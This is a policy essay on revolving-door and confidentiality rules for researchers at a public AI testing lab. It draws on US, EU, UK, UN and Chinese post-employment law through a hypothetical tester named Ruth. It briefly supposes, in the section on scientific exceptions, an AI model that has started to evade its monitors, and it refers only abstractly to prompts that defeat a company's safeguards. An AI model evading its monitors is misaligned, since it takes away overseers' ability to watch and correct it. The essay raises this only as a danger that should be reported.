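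The lab then has to decide how specific to be. A clause that covers "all confidential information" leaves no gaps, but Ruth can't easily tell from it what she can say at A. The European Chemicals Agency sometimes gives departing staff a list of the files they handled, and the Ombudsman praised this for making restrictions concrete. The agency's list supports limits on which files people may work on, but a lab could use its access records to make a similar list for a confidentiality duty. A sensible clause would ban disclosure of all non-public information, but ban use only of the classes of information on the list. Ruth would still have to keep secret anything the lab forgot to list, but she would not have to wonder whether every half-remembered conversation limited her new work.

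The duty also needs an end point for each class of information. It can name the event after which an item would no longer be sensitive. For a safeguard weakness, that could be written notice from the lab that the repair is complete. Training methods may have no such event, so they need an end date. A drafter could use as a model OpenAI's two-year limit, which has an exception for trade secrets, or the OPCW's limit of five years after the job ends.

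For the other classes, a useful backstop is also to have the duty lapse after a set number of years unless the lab renews it in writing for a named item and gives a reason. The lab would then have to check whether its old secrets still matter, and the researcher would not carry an obligation that everyone else had forgotten. The lab could easily justify renewal for a dangerous flaw in a model that people still use. It should also name an office that former staff can ask about repairs.

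The clause on returning materials should cover more than laptops, because testing transcripts, screenshots and notes can end up on a personal phone, in a cloud account or in the saved history of an AI assistant. A departing researcher should return what the lab needs, delete remaining copies under the lab's supervision and sign a statement that none are left. She shouldn't delete anything alone beforehand, because she might destroy public records or evidence that she did nothing wrong.

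The most contentious choice is whether Ruth should also make a promise directly to B. If her only agreement is with the lab, B may have to rely on the lab to enforce it, and years later the lab may have little time or interest. B could enforce a direct promise itself. In the United States, B can already sue over its trade secrets, so a direct promise would mainly help with sensitive information that may not qualify as a trade secret.

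It would also let an AI company sue someone whose job was to find fault with its products. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive for an individual, and testers who expect one might write more cautious reports. A company could also use its own form to add a promise never to criticise it or join a competitor. If a lab agrees to direct undertakings, it should write one standard text for every company. The text should cover only the classes of information in the lab's own duty, with the same end dates and exceptions. The European Commission has less reason to offer such undertakings, because it can compel access without them.

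### An exception for danger and wrongdoing

OpenAI's exit agreements show how an employer that controls the wording can suppress opinions and public criticism along with secrets. Until 2024 the company asked departing employees to promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred people from revealing that the promise existed. After the press published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Protecting model weights did not require these terms.

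A public lab has no equity to withhold from former staff, but a confidentiality duty with no exceptions can still keep them from warning others about a danger. Suppose B releases its model without fixing the weakness Ruth found, and the lab's managers don't press the matter because they want to keep their access. Ruth may be one of the few people who understand the danger, and she would have to either break her duty or say nothing.

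The UN's rules would give her limited help. Staff must report breaches of the organisation's rules to the responsible officials, and the United Nations standards entitle those who do so in good faith to protection against retaliation. But a dangerous product from an outside company breaks none of those rules. The standards also bar staff from ever revealing unauthorised information through the media. An international AI lab would have to write its own exception to the confidentiality duty for dangers like this.

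Since 2016, US trade secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity would not cover Ruth if B's release was reckless but legal. Federal whistleblower law goes further for government staff. Agencies may not enforce a non-disclosure agreement unless it contains a statement preserving employees' rights to report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement with an employer that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include one about danger to health or safety.

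Newer AI laws mainly protect people inside companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Those staff can go to the state attorney general or a federal authority. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the European Commission has launched a confidential tool for technology workers to alert it to illegal conduct. Both could help Ruth if she discovers something alarming at A. Neither replaces an exception in her agreement with the lab, because SB 53 applies to developers' employees and the European tool is for reports of illegal conduct.

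The lab's exception should therefore cover serious danger as well as lawbreaking, and protect a former employee who reasonably believes the danger is real, even if she turns out to be wrong. It should name at least one recipient outside the lab's management, such as an inspector general or a regulator with secure facilities, and let her consult a lawyer first. AI companies might worry that any disgruntled tester could use the exception to leak confidential information. The lab can reassure them by limiting who may receive the technical details. Ruth could give the regulator the exact requests that defeat B's safeguard. If the regulator failed to act and she went public, she could warn people that the model has a serious flaw without explaining how to exploit it.

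## Managing conflicts of interest while staff look for work

A job move usually starts long before anyone resigns. Before Ruth accepted A's offer, she might have spent months messaging and interviewing with the company while she was still testing its model. Suppose one test suggests that the model can help with a dangerous task, but only on some attempts. Ruth has to decide whether to run the test again, how serious to call the result, and whether to put it in the summary or an appendix. If she hopes A will hire her, each choice could slightly favour A, and readers of the report couldn't tell.

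The talks also affect her work on B. A harsh report on B would help A, and if she joins A, she may take with her what she read in B's files while the talks were under way. Keeping her away from A's model therefore solves only part of the problem.

### Do job prospects make officials lenient?

Economists have two rival hypotheses about how the hope of a private job affects an official's work. The rent-seeking hypothesis is that companies hire officials for their influence, which gives officials a reason to go easy on likely employers. The human capital hypothesis is that companies hire officials for their expertise, which gives them a reason to do demanding work and let employers see it.

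deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both ideas on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. In cases with monetary damages, these lawyers obtained larger sums than the others did, but they were no more likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to charge the chief executive.

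The results were stronger for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. When the firm was at the 75th percentile on that measure rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. This fits the human capital hypothesis. For certain outcomes, there were also some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

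The study covers cases only after the SEC had filed civil charges, so it would miss a lawyer who did a favour by never bringing a case. deHaan and colleagues checked for this indirectly by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers would have found harder to drop, and found no difference. This limitation still matters for AI testing, where a researcher can help a company by not following up an odd result.

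*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners who left for law firms that file patent applications had been more lenient toward their future employers, granting them 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. Many examiners move to these firms, which pay better. The study linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each technical field almost at random, and the study could compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

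They also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in the same ZIP code as that employer, which Tabakovic and Wollmann treat as places where the examiner might have hoped to work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that went to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests they were weaker. An unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results alone don't justify cooling-off periods, which might put off talented recruits, and that the prospect of a private job may make examiners work harder.

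The other research they review is mixed. Studies of bank examiners, including one by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi from 2014, have generally not found that banks captured their regulators. Credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, rated companies they later joined higher, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. One of the two studies of these analysts found that those who moved were more accurate overall.

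One possible reason for the different results is whether an official's rigour hurts the prospective employer. A law firm that hires a tough SEC lawyer did not pay the damages in that lawyer's cases, and it makes its money from clients who fear such lawyers. A firm that files patent applications benefits directly when an examiner is generous to its clients. AI testing is closer to the patent case because Ruth's findings could embarrass or delay the company that might hire her.

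But A also needs people who can break its safeguards, and it sees Ruth's skill when the lab tells it about a flaw she found, so her ambition probably encourages rigour when she is looking for flaws. It is more likely to encourage leniency when she judges how serious a flaw is or decides whether to pursue an ambiguous result, because A benefits from a mild verdict and outsiders can't see what she left out. None of these studies covers AI testers, so this is an inference, but it suggests that a lab should focus on severity ratings and decisions to drop a line of testing. A second researcher with no ties to the company could check both, even if nobody has reported a job search.

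### Shares and former employers

Some conflicts exist on a researcher's first day. A recruit from an AI company may still own shares in it or have a right to return there. The lab should ask about both before it assigns any work.

The UK AI Security Institute's arrangement with its chair, Ian Hogarth, is unusually well documented. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), his investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI fell directly within the institute's scope. He sold his shares in the first three at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened to those companies while he led the institute. He arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial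 interest.

Hogarth kept his position at Plural, an investment firm, on condition that he recused himself from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. A lab could adapt much of this for ordinary staff, although a researcher may find it hard to sell shares in a private company quickly. She should not test that company's models until she has sold her shares.

Conflicts involving former employers are harder to manage. Someone on a "tour of duty" from an AI company may expect to return without a job interview, so a rule that applies only once job talks begin would miss the conflict. But if the lab bars all recruits from working on their former employers' models, it loses some of the expertise it hired them for. It could instead let them help design tests and have someone else make the final judgment about their old company.

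### When a job search begins in law

The Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994) summarises a US criminal statute that forbids executive branch employees to participate "personally and substantially" in a government matter that will affect their own financial interests or those of certain people and organisations with ties to them. These include an organisation with which the employee is negotiating a job, so the restriction can apply before the employee accepts an offer.

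A supporting regulation applies even before negotiations start. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2635.603 Definitions*, employees are "seeking employment" once they approach an employer about a possible job or respond to an employer's approach with anything other than a rejection. One of its examples could easily describe an AI tester. A government auditor is working at a contractor's office when a manager there mentions a possible vacancy. By asking what kind of work it would involve, the auditor begins seeking employment under the regulation.

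An employee who offers to discuss a job once the current project is over has already begun seeking employment, but one who refuses to talk to anyone until after leaving government has not. Having an online profile or ignoring a recruiter's message doesn't count as seeking employment. An employee is no longer seeking employment once either side rejects the possibility of a job and all talks stop, or two months after the employee sends an unsolicited CV if the employer has shown no interest.

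While the period lasts, *§ 2635.604* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires employees to recuse themselves from any particular matter they know will have a "direct and predictable effect" on the prospective employer's finances. If Ruth worked at CAISI and asked one of A's engineers about a vacancy, she would probably have to stop testing A's model that day. However, CAISI does not approve models, so A could argue that a test has no predictable effect on its finances. A lab can remove this doubt by stating in its own policy that testing a company's model always counts as having such an effect.

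General work can count too. In another of the regulation's examples, a Food and Drug Administration employee who is drafting criteria for drug research has to stop after starting job talks with a pharmaceutical company. A CAISI researcher writing a testing standard for all developers might be in the same position.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2635.607*, officials who must file public financial disclosure reports, mostly senior ones, must notify an ethics official in writing within three business days after job negotiations begin. Other employees usually don't have to file anything, but they must take no part in work that affects the prospective employer. In a training example used by the Office of Government Ethics, an official arranged visits between agency and contractor staff while negotiating for a job with the contractor. He received a year's probation and a $15,000 fine.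 Prosecutions appear to be rare. A page on the data site TRAC that reproduces the U.S. Code's *Sec. 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* lists two in fiscal year 2026.

Article 11a of the EU Staff Regulations is vaguer. It forbids officials from handling any matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. They must immediately tell the institution if they are given such a matter, and it may take them off it. The article does not mention job talks, so officials have to judge when a recruiter's call has become a personal interest, and those who want the job may be slow to decide that it has.

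### The European Banking Authority's director

The executive director of the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that helps regulate banks, told its chairperson about his job search only after he had received an offer. A recruitment firm called him on 18 April 2019 about a vacancy at the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks. He had interviews in May, June and July, and AFME offered him the post of chief executive on 29 July. He told the chairperson on 1 August.

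He had not recused himself from anything during those three and a half months. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found that he had attended an AFME event in May and had agreed in July to circulate the association's position papers inside the agency. He had also worked on how the EU would apply new international rules on bank capital. The EBA argued that his specific tasks had not created a conflict. It later added that no staff member has a decisive say over regulation, because a board of national supervisors approves its work. The Ombudsman did not find that he had favoured the banks.

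The European Ombudsman criticised the European Banking Authority (EBA) for how it acted after its executive director disclosed his new job. He went on leave and recused himself from regulatory work when he returned on 26 August, but the EBA did not cut off his access to confidential information until 23 September, more than seven weeks after it had learned of the job. The Ombudsman called this delay maladministration and found that the agency should have forbidden the move altogether. The EBA's reply, *Complaint 2168/2019/KR* (2020), conceded that removing his access "took some time" but said that staff had stopped sending him sensitive material when he returned from leave.

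The agency then adopted a policy that treats job negotiations and a decision to leave separately. Staff should tell their line manager about negotiations that others could see as affecting their independence. Once they say they intend to leave, the agency immediately suspends their access to confidential information and then assesses the conflict. After that, it can restore some or all access, make the suspension permanent, or give the person different work.

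The policy has four exceptions. Staff keep their access if they are staying in the EU's service, are moving to another public body in the European Economic Area or to an international organisation, are taking a job unrelated to their current one, or have no relevant confidential information. An AI lab should be careful about copying the exception for unrelated jobs, because it has reason to cut off a researcher's access to the file on an unfixed weakness in a safeguard even if the researcher is leaving to teach.

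The suspension covers email, shared files, specialist databases, encrypted drives and systems that other organisations run. Outside systems matter especially to a public AI lab because its testers may log in to an AI company's own computers. If only B can cancel Ruth's login, the lab has to ask B to do it, and should have agreed with B in advance that it can ask without giving a reason.

### How early to require a report

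The EBA's policy still depends on staff coming forward. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR*, which closed the inquiry in November 2020, acknowledges that the agency can act only once it knows that someone has applied for a potentially problematic job. The Ombudsman had also noted in her earlier findings that telling an employer about a job search is sensitive. Ruth might lose an interesting project or a promotion over a job she never gets.

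Requiring staff to disclose job contacts very early could make this worse. Many staff at the British institute have had offers from AI companies. If every recruiter's message led to a suspension, the best testers would rarely be able to work, and they would soon learn not to mention the messages. A duty that starts with a formal offer would avoid this, but in the EBA's case it would have begun only three days before the director came forward anyway.

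The American rules can make early disclosure less risky for staff. Officials can file a notice before negotiations begin without it counting as an admission of a conflict, and the ethics official who receives it does not have to tell the person's supervisor. EBA staff, by contrast, disclose to their line manager, who may also decide on their next assignment.

A public AI lab could combine the early American trigger with the EBA's immediate suspension, as follows.

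| Event | What Ruth does | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter writes, and she ignores or rejects the approach | Nothing | Nothing |
| She sends A a CV or replies with interest | Tells an ethics officer in confidence and stops work on A's model | Gives that work to a colleague and assigns her no new work on A's rivals |
| A interviews her or discusses terms | Confirms the date in writing | Suspends her access to rivals' secrets and has someone review her recent findings |
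| She accepts an offer or resigns | Tells her manager | Suspends all sensitive access that day, then restores what she needs for the handover |

If a staff member who evaluates companies A and B is looking for a job at A, the lab should cut her access to B's files before her access to A's. A already knows its own secrets, but the longer she can read B's files, the more she could take to A. The lab should also review her findings since her first contact with A, including those on B, in case she was too harsh on B. The review should cover the tests she chose not to run as well.

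Recusal covers informal advice as well as meetings. In another of the US regulation's examples, a drug reviewer who is discussing a job with the company that submitted the application hands the file to a colleague, but may also have to tell the team about the recusal so that nobody asks for advice on the application. This makes it hard to keep job talks confidential, and in a lab of a few dozen people, colleagues will guess why Ruth has suddenly stopped working on A. The lab could make the reason less obvious by regularly rotating testers between companies and by recording all recusals in the same words, whether they result from job talks, shares or a relative's employment.

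Some staff will still hide a job search. The lab can make this less likely by promising that reporting one will not affect pay or promotion, and by treating concealment as misconduct even if the person's test results turn out to be sound. It could also ask AI companies to tell their recruiters that lab staff must report any contact. A company that wants its rivals to trust the lab's results has some reason to agree.

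### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

Clifford's case differs from Ruth's because he planned to hold both jobs at once, and because ARIA funds research and does not test AI models. But the dispute over his appointment shows that a conflict can be too broad for recusal, even if everyone follows the rules.

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford, the chair of ARIA, intended to join Anthropic, according to a letter from the British science minister to Parliament's science committee (McDonald, 2026). They assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to the company's advantage. Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. On 6 September he decided to resign from ARIA, and he agreed to remain as chair until 6 November to allow for a handover.

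Clifford's defenders could point out that the department had known about the job for a month before the announcement and had approved a plan. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the company's argument that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decide on purchases and programme spending. The Next Web adds that Clifford had no sight of ARIA's commercial discussions with Anthropic, which the agency's executives handled with outside lawyers. Nobody alleged that he had done anything improper. His resignation letter gave a different reason for leaving, which was that he did not want the new role to distract from ARIA's work.

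The critics objected to the combination of roles itself. ARIA buys a commercial licence from Anthropic, and Clifford's new job was to represent Anthropic to governments. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant to manage through recusal. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked how much weight the department had given to appearances and whether it would publish its assessment.

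McDonald did not set a threshold in his reply, but he asked officials to review how the department manages conflicts. The safeguards for the final two months suggest how far this conflict extended, since they restricted the agency as well as its chair. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, Clifford's new employer, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic by influencing the wider AI sector. Because ARIA funds a good deal of AI-related research, that could cover much of his job as chair.

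The US regulation comes closer to answering Onwurah's question. If recusal would take away work so central that the employee's ability to do the job would be "materially impaired", the agency may let them take annual or unpaid leave, or take other appropriate action. Staff at a public lab could reach that point quickly. CAISI has agreements with five AI companies, and if Ruth were in job talks with one, her conflict could extend to the other four because they are its rivals, leaving her few unreleased models to test.

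If a staff member reports job talks with a company, the lab could move her to work that doesn't involve any company's secrets, such as training new staff or building tests from public material. If it has no such work, it has to send her home. Unpaid leave would punish her for reporting the talks and give her colleagues a reason to hide theirs. The European Banking Authority put its director on paid leave for his last three months. Paid leave costs more but doesn't discourage disclosure.

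## Choosing what a cooling-off rule forbids

The lab can use a cooling-off rule to limit what Ruth does after she leaves, but it has to decide what the rule should forbid. A contact ban would stop her from lobbying or approaching the lab on A's behalf. A matter ban would stop her from working on files, companies or models she handled at the lab. An employer ban would stop her from joining A, or any company like it, for a fixed time.

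Governments wrote most existing rules to stop former officials from selling their influence or collecting a reward for past favours. Ruth is a tester, and the lab's main worry is that B's secrets will help A. A rule can strictly limit influence and rewards without protecting B.

### The American rule against switching sides

The main US statute is section 207 of the federal criminal code, which the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* sets out in full. The official summary, *18 U.S.C. § 207*, explains that the statute's seven restrictions limit what a person may do for a new employer but don't stop anyone from accepting a job. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Departmental Ethics Office Quick Guide* says the purpose is to prevent former staff from "switching sides" on a matter they worked on in government.

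One restriction is permanent and covers all executive branch staff. A former employee may not contact a federal agency or court on someone else's behalf, with the intent to influence it, about a "particular matter" in which they took part personally and substantially. The matter must have involved specific parties, such as a named company, when the employee worked on it, and the United States must be a party to it or have a direct and substantial interest in it. "Permanent" means for the life of the matter, so the ban may end long before the person retires.

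If Ruth had worked at CAISI, testing A's model would probably count as a particular matter. The Interior guide's definition includes an "isolatable transaction" between identified parties, such as a contract, and CAISI tests models under agreements with named companies. Once at A, Ruth could not ask CAISI to soften its findings on the model she had tested. But if she had helped write an industry-wide testing standard, she could lobby CAISI about it the day after she left, because general policies and standards do not involve specific parties.

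It is harder to decide when one matter ends and another begins. Amending or extending a contract normally continues the same matter, unless its aims change fundamentally. A separate later contract is normally a new matter. A tester who worked under CAISI's original agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI, and then joined that company, would need to work out how much the renegotiation changed. Relevant factors include whether the two matters involve the same facts, parties and confidential information, and how much time has passed.

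A second restriction lasts two years and mainly affects managers. It covers matters that were pending under a person's official responsibility during their last year in government, even if they did no work on them. A manager who recused herself from A's file while discussing a job with A is still subject to this ban, because recusal does not remove official responsibility. The ban would not apply to Ruth, because a researcher who supervises nobody does not have official responsibility even for her own assignments.

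Senior staff also face a one-year ban on contacting their old department to seek official action on any matter, including one that arose after they left. Seniority depends mostly on pay, and the threshold in the Commerce Department's 2026 guidance is a base salary of $197,220. An engineer on loan from a company to an agency under the federal exchange programme counts as senior at any salary. For a few very senior officials, including cabinet members, the ban lasts two years and also covers contact with top appointees across the executive branch.

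The senior ban exempts people who go to work for a university, a state or local government, a hospital or a nonprofit medical research organisation, so they can contact their old department as part of their new job. A nonprofit that studies AI is covered only if it fits one of those categories. In the first year, a former CAISI director could therefore lobby the centre on behalf of a university but not on behalf of an independent AI safety group.

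None of these bans covers lobbying Congress. Only the statute's rule on foreign governments and political parties restricts a former employee from trying to influence members of Congress. A former official could therefore join an AI company and immediately lobby legislators to cut the lab's budget or limit its powers.

### Help behind the scenes

A former employee who never contacts the government can usually work on the same matter for the other side. Ruth could draft A's reply to CAISI's findings, tell A's managers which arguments persuade her former colleagues, and help the team rehearse for a meeting. The Interior guide calls this behind-the-scenes assistance and confirms that neither the permanent nor the two-year ban forbids it.

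Ruth crosses the limit if she intends officials to attribute the information to her. If she tells a colleague at A to pass on her view under her name, that counts as her own communication. An unsigned document can also count. In an opinion for the Office of Government Ethics, the U.S. Department of Justice (2001) concluded that a former senior official would make a prohibited communication through a report if people in the industry and at his old agency might commonly know that he wrote it. This could easily happen in AI testing, where few people have the relevant expertise and former colleagues may recognise a method or a turn of phrase. Ruth could also break the rule by sitting silently in a meeting with officials, which can count as an appearance.

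The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, explained this freedom to departing scientists by email. Doshi (2024) obtained the emails through a freedom of information request for *Revolving door*, an investigation for The BMJ. Doran Fink had spent his last three years at the agency reviewing covid-19 vaccines and was leaving for Moderna, which makes one. The agency's ethics staff told him that the law did not prohibit working "behind the scenes". They gave similar advice to Jaya Goswami, a medical officer who had reviewed Moderna's vaccine and was also joining the company.

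Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the campaign group Public Citizen, called the gap a "critical loophole" and said that former officials could run a whole lobbying campaign as long as they did not make contact themselves. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, thought the ethics staff were doing their job by explaining the law, though he disliked what it allowed. The FDA denied that its advice encouraged indirect lobbying. Its spokesperson said that behind-the-scenes work is not necessarily lobbying, and that a separate disclosure law governs lobbying, according to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door*.

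The emails show what the agency told Fink and Goswami, but not what the two scientists did at Moderna. Lurie seems right to defend the ethics staff, who would have misled the scientists if they had implied that the law forbade this work. The problem is in the statute, and an AI lab with the same rule would have to give Ruth the same advice.

Congress has closed the gap in a few areas. For example, a former official who worked on trade or treaty negotiations during their last year in government may not, for one year after leaving, use certain non-public information to "represent, aid, or advise" anyone about those negotiations. The ban applies only if the official had access to the information, it is exempt from public release, the agency had designated it, and the official knew or had reason to know of the designation.

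This part of section 207 comes closest to what B needs. It covers private advice as well as lobbying, and it depends on what the person knows. The designation requirement makes it fairer, because former officials can find out which information they may not use. A lab could use its list of what Ruth has seen in the same way. As written, though, the restriction applies only to trade and treaty talks, so it wouldn't cover Ruth's advice to A about training a model.

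The rule on foreign governments also covers advice, but only if the former official was senior and intends to influence a US government decision. Oddly, a senior CAISI official who moved to the UK AI Security Institute would be barred for a year from helping the British government influence American policy, but one who joined OpenAI could advise the company on how to influence CAISI.

### Exceptions for scientists and international organisations

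Section 207 lets former staff give the government scientific or technological information even if a contact ban would otherwise apply. Either they must follow procedures the agency accepts, or the agency's head must publish a certification that they have outstanding technical qualifications, that the matter requires those qualifications and that their involvement serves the national interest.

The exception applies even when the information concerns a disputed question or is influential in itself, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Post-Employment Conflict of Interest Restrictions* (2008). In one example, a Marine Corps engineer helped write the specifications for a rifle and then joined the company that makes it. He may attend a tense meeting with the Marines and report metallurgical test results that support the company's case, but he may not argue that the Marines owe the company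 an advance payment.

This exception would let Ruth show CAISI that a fault in its test had made A's model look more dangerous than it was, but not argue that CAISI should delay its report until after A's launch. Her technical point might still be the main reason CAISI decided to delay. A contact ban with this exception may therefore do little to limit the influence of someone whose authority comes from technical skill.

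But a lab has good reasons to keep the exception. If Ruth discovers at A that a model has started to evade its monitors, the lab should want her to call. Procedures can reduce the risk of favouritism. The Office of Government Ethics suggests that agencies could require people to invoke the exception before they speak, inform an ethics official, separate technical meetings from other business, or limit communications to formats that leave less room for personal influence. An AI lab could accept most technical material only in writing while it assesses how serious a finding is, and keep a separate emergency line for urgent dangers.

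Another exception covers work for an international organisation in which the United States participates. The table in the NRC's *18 U.S.C. § 207 Exceptions and Waivers* (2021) shows that it lifts all seven of section 207's restrictions, while the scientific exception lifts only four. The US Secretary of State must certify in advance that the work is in the country's interests. If the United Nations set up an AI lab and hired someone from CAISI, the certification would allow that person to represent the lab in talks with CAISI. It would not release them from any duty to keep B's secrets.

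### European rules that can forbid a particular job

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations gives the institution much more discretion. For two years after leaving, officials must give notice before taking up any new occupation, paid or unpaid. If the work is related to what they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. The European Ombudsman thought the European Banking Authority should have used this power to stop its director from joining a banking lobby group.

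The article can therefore lead to a contact ban, a matter ban or an employer ban, depending on the decision in each case. If Ruth had worked at the AI Office, the Commission could let her join A on condition that she did no work on models that compete with B's, or it could forbid the move. It would have to show that protecting B's secrets is one of its own legitimate interests, which should not be difficult because it has a treaty duty to protect professional secrets.

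The institution must also, in principle, prohibit former senior officials from lobbying its staff for their new employer or clients for 12 months on matters they were responsible for in their last three years. This combines a contact ban with a matter limit, so a former senior official could still lobby former colleagues on an unrelated subject. It is narrower than the American one-year ban, which covers any matter before the official's former department.

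Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover civil servants, including those at the AI Security Institute. They address the risk that the hope of a future job could influence civil servants' work, the misuse of contacts in government, and the advantage a company could gain from what a new employee knows, expressly including commercially sensitive information about its competitors.

Civil servants below the senior grades must apply for permission to take some outside jobs, including any where they have had access to commercially sensitive information about a competitor of their new employer. Ruth would have to apply before joining A because of what she knows about B, even if she had never tested A's model. The conditions can include a waiting period, limits on dealings with government, and limits on work involving named competitors. The most senior officials are also subject to a general two-year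 ban on lobbying the government.

The European and British rules are flexible, but under them Ruth may not know what she can do at A until an official decides. Under the American rule, she could read section 207 and know that she may take the job. The European and British rules could also lead to different conditions for two testers with similar knowledge. A public lab could reduce the uncertainty by publishing standard conditions for common cases, such as when a tester has seen a rival's training methods.

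### Rules that keep people out of a company

The United Nations' *Post-employment restrictions* (2006), a Secretary-General's bulletin, sets an employer ban for UN Secretariat staff who take part in buying goods and services. For a year after leaving, they may not seek or accept a job with a UN supplier if they dealt with it in a purchasing role during their last three years at the UN. For two years, they also may not contact the UN on anyone else's behalf about purchasing matters they had been responsible for.

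The bulletin lists 13 activities that count as involvement in procurement, from drafting specifications to auditing the process, and the person's involvement must have been "personal, significant and substantive". Testing an AI model is not on the list, so at a UN AI lab, Ruth would be covered only if she had also helped the lab buy something. She could not join A for a year if she had helped choose it for a paid contract, but she could start the day after she left if A had only let the lab test its model for free.

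US banking law is a closer parallel to AI testing, because bank examiners inspect private companies and read their confidential records. Since December 2005, senior examiners have had to wait a year after leaving before taking paid work from any bank they were responsible for during at least two of their last 12 months in the job. The ban also covers any company that controls the bank, but not the bank's other affiliates.

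The one-year restriction covers few bank examiners, however. *One Year Post Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), a joint rule from four banking agencies published in the Federal Register, applies only to examiners who had continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining a particular bank. That work must have been a substantial part of their job and required routine contact with the bank's staff. The rule leaves out examiners who led only a targeted review, for example of a bank's information systems, and those who divided their time among many banks. The Federal Reserve's current version, *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) in the eCFR, keeps these criteria.

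The agencies explained that examiners with narrower roles are unlikely to develop the kind of relationship with one bank that worried Congress. Excluding such roles makes sense if the aim is to prevent favours, but a rule meant to protect secrets would then miss some of the people who matter most. A red-teamer who attacks the safeguards of five companies in turn may never have lead responsibility for any of them, but may know an unrepaired weakness in each.

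The rule also bars the wrong employer for protecting a company's secrets. Suppose an AI safety lab copied it and put a colleague of Ruth's in charge of all testing of A's models. He could not join A for a year, but he could join B immediately and take A's secrets with him. The UN purchasing rule has the same limitation, since a person who has read a supplier's confidential bid can go straight to a rival that never dealt with the UN. Both rules still make it harder for a company to reward a lenient official with a job.

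The banking rule's treatment of consultants is more useful to an AI lab. A former senior examiner may join a consulting firm that works for the bank, as long as they do not personally take part in that work. This lets them earn a living while staying away from one client. An AI lab could use the same approach if Ruth joined a testing company that served both A and B.

China's rules for people who handle state secrets directly target what those people know. Article 46 of the state secrets law, as published in Xinhua's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), requires a waiting period (*tuomi qi*, roughly "a period for shedding secrets") after they leave. During this period, they may not take jobs or travel abroad in breach of the applicable rules. Their duty of secrecy continues afterward.

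The State Council's implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), also ban former staff from using the state secrets they know to provide services to any organisation or individual, or to seek benefits. The provision states no time limit. Before leaving, staff must attend a reminder interview and sign a confidentiality promise, while the employer cancels their access to classified systems and sets the length of the waiting period.

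These provisions would cover Ruth's private advice to A, which section 207 mostly does not restrict. But they apply only if the information is a state secret, meaning its release could harm national security or interests. That can include scientific and technical information, but a company's training method does not qualify just because a competitor would value it. The law also does not list which jobs are forbidden. The restriction on foreign travel would be hard to justify for someone who knows only how B's next chatbot performed, and it would put off many researchers who work with colleagues abroad.

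### Which rules would protect company B

The table shows how each rule would affect Ruth if she had been an ordinary tester who helped test models from A and B, took no part in purchasing, and now wanted to join A. The row on bank examiners assumes an AI lab has copied that rule.

| Rule | Could she join A immediately? | Would it keep B's secrets out of her work? |
|---|---|---|
| US section 207 | Yes | No; she could advise A privately |
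| EU Article 16 | Only after giving notice, and the institution could forbid it | Only if the institution forbids the job or sets a suitable condition |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Only after applying | Only if the department delays the job or sets a suitable condition |
| UN purchasing rule | Yes | No |
| US bank examiner rule | Probably, because she did not lead the testing of A | No |
| Chinese state secrets rules | Only if the job complied with the rules for her waiting period | Yes, for any information that is a state secret |

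Section 207 is the most detailed of these rules, but it would protect B least from the harm B is likely to fear. Its permanent ban would stop Ruth from arguing A's case to CAISI about the tests she ran on A's model. B's secrets would come up instead in A's planning meetings, which the ban does not cover because no federal official is present.

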